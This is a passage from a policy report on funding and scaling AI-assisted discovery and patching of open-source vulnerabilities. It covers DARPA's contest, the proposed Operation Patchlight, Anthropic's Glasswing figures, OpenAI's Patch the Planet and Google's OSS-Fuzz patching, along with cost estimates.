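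Other operators have been slower. DARPA introduced teams to them and briefed industry councils, but Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" by the time of the report. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, said some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment and others thought their own staff were enough. Some were interested but could not get permission. A mass-hardening programme is meant to protect these same organisations, and cheaper AI does not remove any of these obstacles.

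Operators can still benefit without taking part, through repairs to the open-source libraries in their equipment. Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, considers this a way to help an industry before it is ready to cooperate.

### What the contest could not test

The contest showed that software can search two dozen varied projects in six days and draft a usable patch for most of the flaws planted in them. That is a narrower claim than DARPA's slogan that automated patching is "Fast, Scalable, Cost-effective". Team Atlanta spent about $4,300 per project. At that rate, one search of 570 libraries the size of curl would cost about $2.5 million, half the Great Refactor's AI budget. The comparison is rough, because the contest's projects varied in size and most of its challenges covered only a short change to the code.

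Maintainers could not refuse patches during the contest. The organisers' software accepted any patch that passed the tests, even if it was ugly, hard to maintain or contrary to what the project wanted. Teams also did not have to persuade anyone that a flaw mattered. DARPA reported how many patches the teams supplied for real flaws, but not how many the maintainers had accepted.

The contest also did not cover deployment. A patch earned full points if it arrived in minutes, although the owner of a bedside monitor might wait a year for the update. The 45-minute average therefore measures only the time to produce a patch, which was never the slowest step.

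A third gap is code without fuzzing harnesses, because the organisers left five such challenges out of the scoring. Two of them used FreeRTOS and lwIP, an operating system and a networking library for small devices. The Ripple20 flaws were in a library much like lwIP, so the contest provides the least evidence about one of the places where old C code does most harm.

Without a harness, a system has nothing to run its inputs through and cannot easily confirm a flaw or test a repair. Somebody has to write the harness first, and a poor one may never reach the dangerous code. AI can help write harnesses too, and DARPA has released a tool called SHERPA that does this automatically. The organisers had planted the flaws, so they could calculate that the finalists missed 14% of them. For a neglected library with a new harness and no planted flaws, nobody would know what share had been missed.

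## Operation Patchlight: a $2.4 billion plan to find and fix flaws with public money

After its contest, DARPA paid the finalists to find flaws in real projects and still had money left. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes spending $2.4 billion over three years to do such work across the open-source code that infrastructure depends on, and to help the people who install the repairs. His plan, IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (August 2025), appeared in the same collection as the Great Refactor. It would repair existing code instead of replacing it, and its budget is about 24 times the Great Refactor's. The US government would organise the effort, though companies and philanthropists could provide some of the money.

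### Why nobody pays to repair shared code

Brundage calls open-source security a classic market failure. An attacker who exploits a flaw keeps the proceeds, which can be millions of dollars from one ransomware attack. Someone who fixes the flaw protects everyone who uses the code but gets only a small share of the benefit, so each user has a reason to wait for somebody else to look for flaws.

Suppose 10,000 companies use a library with a flaw that costs $50,000 to find and fix, and each company can expect to lose $500 if nobody fixes it. Fixing it would save them $5 million in total, or 100 times the cost, but no single company would spend $50,000 to save $500. A criminal who expects $1 million from one victim would spend the $50,000.

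The problem is smaller when one user is big enough to gain from making the repair alone, as Google was with giflib. It is worst for libraries with many small users, because these libraries often have few maintainers. Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reports that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two poorly paid people.

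Brundage's main example is American hospitals. Cyber incidents cost the country's health care sector more than $15 billion in 2023, and preventing 16% of a year's losses on that scale would pay for Patchlight. But this comparison is generous to Patchlight because, as Brundage acknowledges, many break-ins result from missing safeguards, such as a second login step, rather than software flaws.

### Where the money would go

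| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source security | $100 million | rest of 2025 |
| | $300 million | 2026 |
| | $1 billion | 2027 |
| Grants for defenders' tools | $1 billion | no yearly split |
| Total direct funding | $2.4 billion | three years |
| AI access from companies, requested separately | at least $1 billion a year | five years |

The open-source money would go to non-profits such as Alpha-Omega, a grant-maker within the Linux Foundation. They would spend it on computing for intensive AI searches for flaws and for drafting patches, and on people to choose the codebases, check flaws and patches by hand, and deal with maintainers. AI companies would give maintainers early access to each new model, free or at a low price, and the government could reward the companies with faster approval for data centres.

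The last row of the table is for software that infrastructure operators already use. That row brings the plan's total to $7.4 billion, two-thirds of which is AI access. Brundage values that access at customer prices, so providing it would cost the companies much less.

### Paying the people who install patches

Hospitals take 491 days on average to apply a critical security update to their equipment, according to figures Brundage cites. Many administrators of critical systems work alone or in small teams, and attackers constantly exploit known flaws that these teams haven't had time to patch. Security start-ups mostly ignore these teams' organisations because large corporations buy far more licences.

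The $1 billion in grants would pay companies and non-profits to build AI assistants for these administrators. If a patch clashed with other software on a hospital's network, the assistant would suggest changes to make the two work together and would write the documentation.

Without this part of the plan, the search for flaws could make hospitals less safe for a while. Suppose a hospital needs 100 critical updates a year and takes 491 days to install each one. About 135 are then outstanding at any time. If AI triples the number of updates and each still takes 491 days, the backlog rises to about 400, and attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw it repairs. To keep the backlog at 135, the hospital would have to install each update in 164 days.

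So Brundage is right to fund both ends, although an assistant only saves labour and can't remove other causes of delay, such as recertification.

### Whether so much money could be spent well that fast

Alpha-Omega paid out just over $7 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*. Half went to security engineers at major open-source foundations, $1.75 million to package registries (the sites from which programmers download libraries), and $1.25 million to more than 60 audits, or about $21,000 each. Brundage's $1 billion for 2027 is about 140 times Alpha-Omega's 2025 total.

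The first $100 million would have been difficult to spend in 2025. Alpha-Omega's current grant cycle takes 12 weeks from application to payment. At that pace, an organisation that opened the day Brundage published would have made its first payments in November.

Money can be spent faster on computing than on people, but computing is no longer the scarce resource. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

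Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* provides a basis for estimating the cost of reviewing the rest. It describes a programme that has placed 26 security engineers in 11 open-source communities since May 2026. From two-week surveys, Alpha-Omega projects that these engineers will validate, sort or repair about 7,300 findings in six months, or 280 each. At that rate, 82 engineers could work through Anthropic's other 23,000 candidates in six months, for about $8 million at the Great Refactor's salaries. The full cost would be higher because repairing a finding takes much more work than sorting it, but $100 million could plausibly have been spent well on this kind of work.

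The $1 billion for 2027 is harder to justify. It would pay for 5,000 engineers, about 190 times as many as Alpha-Omega has placed. Few people with these skills are out of work, so hiring thousands would take many from companies that also need them. Most of the money would therefore have to go to computing, which would help only if AI could do much more of the checking.

Small sums spent on staff have produced quick results. Drupal, a content-management system, received funding for engineers to support its volunteer security team, and it published 256 security advisories between June and October 2026, or about 51 a month. Over the previous 30 months, it had published fewer than nine a month. The increase shows that the team handled a surge of reports, but not how many websites installed the fixes.

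More searching can also overload the maintainers who handle reports. The OpenSSL team says its security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. A large public programme would need to share its findings with other searchers, or it would pay for many duplicate discoveries.

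### Whether it would let companies off

Companies that sell products containing open-source code are responsible for keeping those products safe, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes this a legal duty for manufacturers that extends to the open-source parts. If a government pays for the repairs, manufacturers may spend less on them. Brundage asks AI companies for contributions but doesn't require any from the businesses that build on open-source code.

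A legal duty doesn't fully solve the market failure, though. A manufacturer can meet it by repairing its own copy of a library, which leaves everyone else exposed, or by waiting for a competitor to fix the original. Many manufacturers also lack the staff to make repairs. Quincy Castro, security chief at the software security company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used AI to find flaws they were not equipped to fix.

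Companies do pay for security work when they can sell the result. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have put $5 billion, twice Patchlight's direct budget, behind Lightwell, a project to secure open-source packages for Red Hat's business customers. A public programme that gave away the same repairs might displace some of this spending, but it would also reach hospitals and volunteers who are not Red Hat customers. That risk is a good reason to start with libraries that no company is paying to secure. The government could also ask manufacturers to match its grants.

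### Half-measures and the missing finishing line

Brundage thinks a lack of ambition is a greater risk to the plan than technical failure. Maintainers and administrators have many competing priorities and might not notice a small programme among the new AI products. But Brundage also writes that the plan can easily scale to different budgets. Drupal's experience fits the second claim better, since a small grant helped one project without a national campaign.

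There is a better argument against half-measures, which is that an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a bedside monitor contains 50 libraries, each with a 10% chance of having a flaw that attackers can easily find and use. The chance that the monitor has at least one is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

Clearing 25 of the libraries lowers this only to 93%, while clearing 45 lowers it to 41%, so most of the protection comes from the last libraries cleared. This pattern applies to a determined attack on one particular device. When criminals are looking for any victim they can find, halving the number of flaws might come closer to halving the harm.

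Brundage does not say how much work would complete the job. The goal is "cyberdefense dominance", which the country would approach "asymptotically", getting ever closer without reaching it. The plan sets no target for how many libraries to clear or how quickly hospitals should install updates. That is realistic, because nobody knows how many flaws remain, but it leaves Congress with no way to judge whether $1 billion a year is too little or when it could stop paying.

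### Who has paid since August 2025

The US government has taken on the coordination Patchlight proposes, but not the budget. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of vulnerabilities from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. It is based in the Treasury, with help from the Pentagon and CISA (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). According to the White House (2026), it uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", and the July announcement includes no new funding. Gold Eagle is also meant to reduce duplicate scanning, which would help with the problem Torvalds complained about. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown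 but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Most of the new cash has come from AI and technology companies.

| Date in 2026 | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years |
| March | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) | $12.5 million |
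| April | Anthropic | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $2.5 million, possibly part of the $12.5 million |
| April | Anthropic | Apache Software Foundation | $1.5 million |
| April | First donation to Apache's $10 million AI initiative | Apache Software Foundation | $1.75 million, possibly including Anthropic's $1.5 million |
| June | OpenAI | Rust Foundation | $600,000, including membership fees |

The Linux Foundation (2026) reports the March gift, the Rust Foundation (2026) reports the June one, and Alpha-Omega's news page describes Apache's initiative. Anthropic announced its April gifts with Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws. Willison (2026) recalls in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* that the foundation had withdrawn an application for a US National Science Foundation grant three months before Anthropic's gift.

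These gifts total $16–20 million, depending on the overlaps. Alpha-Omega's 2025 spending brings the total to $23–27 million, or 6–7% of the $400 million that Brundage wanted for open-source security by the end of 2026. This excludes European public money, such as the German funding for the zlib audit, and the time of companies' own engineers. But these omissions would have to be worth more than $370 million to close the gap, over 50 times what Alpha-Omega spent in 2025.

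AI companies have been more generous with access to their models. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, whose participants can also use them on their own systems. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* adds $35 million for organizations that help open-source maintainers. The combined maximum of $135 million is 13.5% of one year of the access Brundage requested and nearly nine-tenths of the company support counted here. Most of the help therefore pays for AI use, while the longest queue is for human review. When the March gift was announced, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams, and wanted help sorting the reports.

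Alpha-Omega hopes to bring AI security tools to at least 10,000 critical projects. Spread evenly, the $12.5 million would give each project $1,250, or about a day and a half of an engineer's time. Patchlight's $1.4 billion for open source would come to $140,000 per project.

None of these gifts resembles the $1 billion fund for defenders' tools. The closest equivalent is the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) launched in October. It provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect power, water and transport systems. In the same announcement, the company said that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

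Later that month, flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, contributed to widespread outages. PHP is one of the 11 communities where Alpha-Omega pays engineers, so the outages suggest that a programme of this size can buy little protection. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, argued that corporations should give such projects both money and people. Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026) quotes Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, who doubts that people will care enough to act even now.

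## Company programmes to find and fix flaws: Glasswing, Patch the Planet and OSS-Fuzz

No government has paid for repairs on the scale of Operation Patchlight, but AI companies have begun to do some of this work. In 2026 Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws under Project Glasswing, OpenAI began sending security engineers to help maintainers through Patch the Planet, and Google added automatic patches to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service. Glasswing shows most clearly which stages hold up the work, because Anthropic publishes figures for each stage from suspected flaw to repair.

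### A model for defenders first

Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. These partners were to secure their software before other companies developed similar models. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, and explained in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. Zemlin lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company was adding more by June.

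Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters report, puts Glasswing's total at over 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. Outsiders cannot check these numbers because companies repair their own products privately. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the part of the programme in which Anthropic itself reports flaws to open-source projects.

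### From suspected flaws to patches

By 22 May, Anthropic's scan of open-source code had found 23,019 suspected flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of the four grades security teams usually use to rank flaws by the harm they could do.

Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical severity. From this, Anthropic projects that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are real flaws of high or critical severity. The projection assumes that the unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate, which is optimistic if the firms checked the most convincing ones first.

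Anthropic estimated that it had reported only 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws of the same severity.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes totals for all severities from the web page on which Anthropic tracks the scan. By the same date, Anthropic had privately reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects to the maintainers, who had patched 97. It had sent 1,129 of these reports without checking them, at maintainers' request. Excluding the high and critical flaws leaves 1,066 lesser ones, of which maintainers had patched 22, or 2%. They seem to be repairing the serious flaws first, as they should.

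The latest figures from Anthropic (2026) are dated 2 November. The table covers all severities.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported flaws still without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

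The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, but the number still waiting for one has tripled. Between the two dates, reported flaws increased by about 21 a day and patches by about three.

The gap remains even when recent reports are excluded. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 would still have had no patch more than five months later, well past the usual 90-day deadline. Some of the 967 have probably turned out to be duplicates or mistakes, which make up 28% of the entries in Anthropic's public record. Removing the same share from the 1,596 still leaves about 520 without a patch, or 45% of the remaining reports. The true number could be lower, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory.

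Checking suspected flaws has fallen further behind than repair. Between early October and 2 November, Anthropic added almost 9,000 suspected flaws to the 29,000 or so it already had, but its count of reviewed ones grew by only a few hundred. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) estimated in June that the company would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog at its pace until then. At the average pace since May, reporting the November backlog would take more than four years. Reviewers would reject many of the suspected flaws, but they have to check them to find out which.

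Of the 95 CVE entries that Anthropic lists publicly, 66 (69%) are memory errors, which fits the usual estimate for C and C++. One is an overflow in dnsmasq, the small networking tool that the Great Refactor gives as an example. But Rust would not have prevented the flaw that Anthropic chose to describe in May, which was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine.

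### Why repairs lag behind

Before Anthropic reports a flaw, its staff or an outside firm normally has to reproduce it, reassess its severity, check whether somebody has already fixed it, and write a detailed report. The maintainers then have to patch the flaw. Anthropic said in May that patching a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

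Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: many reports were recent, its count missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Those reports are no longer recent, and missed patches are unlikely to account for most of the 4,458 open reports. Overload is the best explanation, and the May update supports it. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable, generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, about 100 a day compared with three a day in the open-source scan. The companies' flaws may have been easier to fix, but they also had paid staff who could change the code without persuading a volunteer first.

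Anthropic added to maintainers' workload by reporting some flaws more than once. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals fell in November because many reported flaws duplicated Anthropic's other findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The November figures count only 3,225 flaws that Anthropic reported directly. If duplicates and withdrawn findings explain the difference, about a third of those reports wasted the maintainers' time.

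In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which searches the code of projects that sign up and sends them the results without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) presents it as a service for projects that can already keep up with checked reports of serious flaws. Sending unchecked results shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to maintainers. Stenberg said in November that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. His team had assessed 25 of them, and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. curl is a hard case because so many people have already searched it for flaws. Since 26 October its maintainers have handled reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

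For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also cuts maintainers' deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for others. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days. Anthropic commits to seeking agreement on a manageable pace before it sends a project a large number of reports.

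The argument for shorter deadlines is that someone else can find a flaw while its first finder keeps it secret. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had probably found them first. But a shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more hours to work on a patch, and if the patch isn't ready after 30 days, publishing the flaw alerts attackers before users can fix it.

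### Doubts about Anthropic's figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Schneier objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details outsiders needed to check its claims. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. One reader replied that nobody could be sure of that without the details Anthropic had withheld.

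Some of the confusion comes from mixing counts. Another reader of Schneier's post compared 23,019 suspected flaws of every severity with 75 patches for high and critical flaws only. Those numbers give a patch rate of 0.3%, but maintainers had patched 6% of all the flaws reported to them and 14% of the high and critical ones.

Anthropic partly meets the demand for evidence by publishing a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the full write-up, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Nobody can work out the write-up from the hash, but changing a single letter of the write-up would give a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had the same write-up when it posted the hash. A match does not show that the flaw was real or serious. By November, the published hashes covered only 7,349 findings, or 19% of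 the total.

A more definite problem is that Claude rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, compared the ratings for flaws that both had graded. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers rate only some flaws, usually in a published advisory, so these percentages may not hold for the rest. But an error of this size matters because the ratings are supposed to help a volunteer with 50 reports and time for only five choose which to read.

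Anthropic says this is because many projects have their own rules for grading flaws, which Claude does not see. The outside firms take such rules into account, and in the November figures they gave the same rating as Claude for 88% of 1,868 flaws. This looks much better than Garrity's result, but the sample probably favours agreement, because Anthropic reports serious flaws first and a flaw that a firm has downgraded is therefore less likely to be included. In May the firms had confirmed the high or critical rating for only 69% of the flaws they judged to be real, compared with 96% in the November sample. Claude's ratings may also have improved in the meantime.

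Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner, has seen the same fault in other models. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance. A project can help by writing down what does and does not count as a security problem. When the maintainers of pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, did this, the firm's searches produced far fewer false alarms.

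VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure", citing 217 fixed flaws, only 15 of them fixed since September. KIberblick checked this against Anthropic's figures. The 217 are flaws that the public record marks as fixed, while Anthropic counts 629 for which maintainers have released a patch, 208 more than in September. VulnCheck is right that Anthropic's records are confusing, but it chose the lower count and has a product to sell.

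VulnCheck's doubts about accuracy are better founded. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are real, but this rate covers only the 6,376 that outside firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it is weak evidence of how many unchecked reports are worth a maintainer's time.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But maintainers who receive a private report can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, so a successful programme would also result in few exploited flaws. Anthropic had not replied to questions about the criticism when Poireault published on 11 November.

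### Patch the Planet: engineers who bring patches

OpenAI started Patch the Planet on 22 June with Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), each project's maintainers first say what help they want. An engineer then searches the code with OpenAI's models. Before reporting a flaw, the engineer reproduces it, removes duplicates, checks it against the project's documentation and reconsiders its severity. The engineer also writes patches in the form the maintainers prefer, and the maintainers decide what to accept. Trail of Bits gives each selected project a full week of an engineer's time.

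The first targets included curl, the Go and Python languages, and Sigstore, which helps users confirm where software came from. Much of the work went into tools for finding more flaws. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete set of fuzzing harnesses and test inputs for the compression library zlib in under a day. Trail of Bits estimates that this would have taken one of its specialists two to three weeks. Another tool uses past CVEs to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. A third applies differential testing to encryption libraries that implement the same standard, which can reveal faults that do not crash the program, like wolfSSL's.

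In the first week, engineers sent 64 sets of changes to 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37. By early November the programme had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Engineers and maintainers had written 679 patches, of which 472 were in the projects' code and 207 were waiting for a decision.

That means 23% of the reported issues had an accepted fix, nearly twice the 12.4% in Anthropic's scan, even though Patch the Planet started later. The comparison is not quite fair, because maintainers had applied to take part and some of the early changes added tests or features rather than repairing vulnerabilities. Still, the figures point to a different bottleneck, which is writing patches. Maintainers had already accepted 70% of the patches, but 1,376 issues had none. The project would probably benefit from more engineers, but not from more reports.

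Good reports can lead to quick repairs even without a ready-made patch. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, received several private reports in the first week and wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. The publication KIberblick runs a much smaller search, in which people check every finding before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are self-reported and cover few projects, but they suggest that checking first is worth the delay.

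Trail of Bits has published anonymous comments from maintainers who took part. One project had been audited the year before and searched many times with AI since, yet the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another maintainer wrote that the patches "only needed minor tweaks", and that other AI reports were usually right about the bug but wrong about the project's security model. The firm chose these comments, so they are all favourable. But they also show that even accurate reports can create a backlog. One satisfied maintainer said it would take a while to get through all the findings, and another now had hundreds of them.

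Even well-supported repairs can be slow. Calif, another security firm in the programme, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. OpenAI's October article *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work by PHP's maintainers, researchers and companies such as Cloudflare to prepare the fix and other protections before the public announcement. Anthropic's new deadline would have expired after 30 days, or 44 with the extension. The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw during or before those two months, so attackers might have too.

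Two industry groups are trying to keep such duplicate work from reaching maintainers. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group of two dozen companies led by Chainguard, which aims to merge duplicate reports and batch the rest for maintainers. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, though some patches may still have been awaiting a maintainer's approval. The other group, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, offers a shared response team and a standard disclosure process.

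### OSS-Fuzz: patches without an engineer for each project

Google's approach needs less human work per project. OSS-Fuzz has run fuzzers on open-source code since 2016 and has reported tens of thousands of bugs. On 29 July 2026, Google connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent that writes patches (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*).

CodeMender starts with an input that has already crashed the program, so there are very few false alarms. It uses the crash details and surrounding code to explore several possible causes in parallel, then writes a patch. It then rebuilds the program, retries the input and runs tests, as RoboDuck did in DARPA's contest. For now, Google's engineers also read each proposed patch before the maintainers receive it with the bug report.

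Projects in C or C++ that already use OSS-Fuzz get the patches automatically and can opt out. Google sends none to projects that ban AI-written code. The service covers only memory errors that its fuzzers detect, so it would not repair a flaw like the one that allowed forged certificates in wolfSSL. It also doesn't help neglected libraries that have no fuzzing harness. Within those limits, it could reach far more projects than Trail of Bits can, because nobody has to spend a week with each one.

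Kilian and Ingram give no figures for how many patches maintainers have accepted and quote no maintainers, so the results cannot yet be compared with Patch the Planet's. Maintainers' opinions of AI-written patches may be improving. Zemlin reports that the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman was sceptical of them at first but later called some "pretty good".

However, Google plans to keep the human review only for the trial period. CodeMender's automatic checks resemble those in Team Atlanta's 2026 tests, where about one in five of the best agents' patches passed every check but was still wrong. If CodeMender had a similar error rate, ending the review would leave maintainers to catch those mistakes. Google could clarify CodeMender's error rate by publishing how often its engineers now reject patches that have passed every automatic check.

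## Targets, costs and timing compared

Every hardening programme has to choose which code to harden, pay for the work and get somebody to accept the result. The table compares the main programmes.

| Programme | Who picks the code | How much | Rule | Cost | Timetable | Who must accept the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Refactor | The new non-profit, with an advisory board | 100 million lines | Use, upkeep, security importance, difficulty | $98 million | Before 2030 | Maintainers, Linux distributions, users |
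| TRACTOR | DARPA's evaluators | Two sets of small programs, three larger projects | A range of C features | Perhaps $30 million | Began June 2025 | The evaluators |
| giflib, Bun and Copilot rewrites | The companies | One program each | Their own needs | $165,000 (Bun), $120,000 (Copilot) | Done in 2026 | The same companies |
| Ubuntu's Rust tools | Canonical | Over 100 utilities, plus `sudo` | What Ubuntu installs by default | No published total | March 2025 to October 2026 | Canonical and Ubuntu's users |
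| Signal proof | Google DeepMind | Part of one library | Wide use | No published figure | Four weeks | A proof checker, and experts who read the specification |
| AI Cyber Challenge | The organisers | 24 projects | Infrastructure or healthcare depends on them | $22.5 million in funding and top prizes | Six-day final in 2025 | Scoring software |
| Operation Patchlight | Non-profits with public grants | No number | Heavy use in infrastructure | $2.4 billion | Three years | Maintainers, then administrators |
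| Anthropic's open-source scan | Anthropic | Over 1,000 projects | Much of the internet runs on them | No published figure | No end date | Maintainers |
| Patch the Planet | OpenAI and Trail of Bits | 72 codebases | Maintainers apply | No published figure | No end date | Maintainers |
| OSS-Fuzz patches | Google | C and C++ projects already in OSS-Fuzz | A fuzzer has crashed the code | No published figure | No end date | Maintainers |

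Projects finished within months when the same company picked the code and accepted the result. Canonical also made both decisions itself, but it had to keep its users' scripts working, and its switch took 19 months. Anthropic and Patch the Planet depend on outside maintainers, and most of the flaws they have reported are still open.

IFP's plan for the Great Refactor gives criteria for choosing code and names three promising kinds, but it doesn't list the libraries to translate. It mentions OpenSSL, dnsmasq, Linux's Bluetooth software and the mail server Exim only as examples of past flaws. DARPA's contest and Anthropic's scan both worked from lists.

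A list of projects matters because 100 million lines can mean very different amounts of work. The contest's projects ranged from 16,000 lines to Wireshark's 4.9 million, so the target could mean anywhere from about 20 projects to 6,250, each with its own maintainers to persuade. Without a list, nobody can say whether five adoption staff are enough. The scans can now help start one, since a C library in which AI still finds memory errors after several rounds of repair is a good candidate for a rewrite.

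### What a line costs

| Work | Cost per line | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by hand, industry estimate | $1,000 | Unclear |
| Proving seL4 correct, at $200,000 per person-year | $460 | Designing and writing the code |
| Great Refactor, whole budget | $0.98 | Upkeep after five years, and users' own costs |
| Great Refactor, AI services only | $0.05 | All staff |
| Bun, AI use before the merge | $0.31 | Sumner's time, the existing tests, later fixes and security reviews |
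| Copilot runtime, per line of Rust | $0.15 | Probably staff time |
| libgit2, translated by Intel's IDEAS | $0.02 | Tests and nearly all repairs |

The $1,000 a line comes from an industry estimate of $1 trillion per billion lines, which Wallach cites without saying who made it or what it covers. At a salary of $200,000, it implies that an engineer finishes 200 lines a year. Sumner thought three engineers could have ported Bun by hand in a year, which at that salary is about $1.12 a line. AI saved less than three-quarters of that. Those engineers would have known the code and had a huge test suite, so most old libraries would cost more to port by hand, but probably not 900 times more. Comparing the Great Refactor's $1 a line with $1,000 therefore exaggerates what AI saves.

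The cost per line of find-and-fix depends on how many flaws the code has. Theori spent $1,590 on computing and models for each correct patch in DARPA's contest. At curl's rough rate of 0.17 flaws per 1,000 lines, that would be 27 cents a line. At one flaw per 1,000 lines, which IFP seems to assume in its savings estimate, it would be $1.59. Repairing code with AI may therefore cost about as much as translating it. But a repaired C library keeps whatever flaws the search missed, so somebody has to pay for another search when a stronger model comes out.

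Cost per line is harder to estimate for Patchlight because Brundage doesn't limit the plan to C or to any amount of code. Patchlight's $1.4 billion for open source would be $14 a line if it covered the same 100 million lines.

### Review costs more than translation

At Bun's price per line, translating 100 million lines would cost about $31 million in AI use, which is within a $98 million budget. The larger unknown is how much of the translated code people would have to read and how fast they could read it.

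With the proposal's allowance for benefits and taxes, a Rust engineer costs $280,000 a year, or $1,120 per working day. If engineers read *v* lines a day and check a share *s* of the code, the cost per line is:

$0.31 + *s* × $1,120 / *v*

The next table assumes that they read everything (*s* = 1) and finish in five years.

| Lines read per day | Engineers needed | Review | Review plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
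| 200 | 400 | $560 million | $591 million |
| 500 | 160 | $224 million | $255 million |
| 1,000 | 80 | $112 million | $143 million |
| 2,000 | 40 | $56 million | $87 million |
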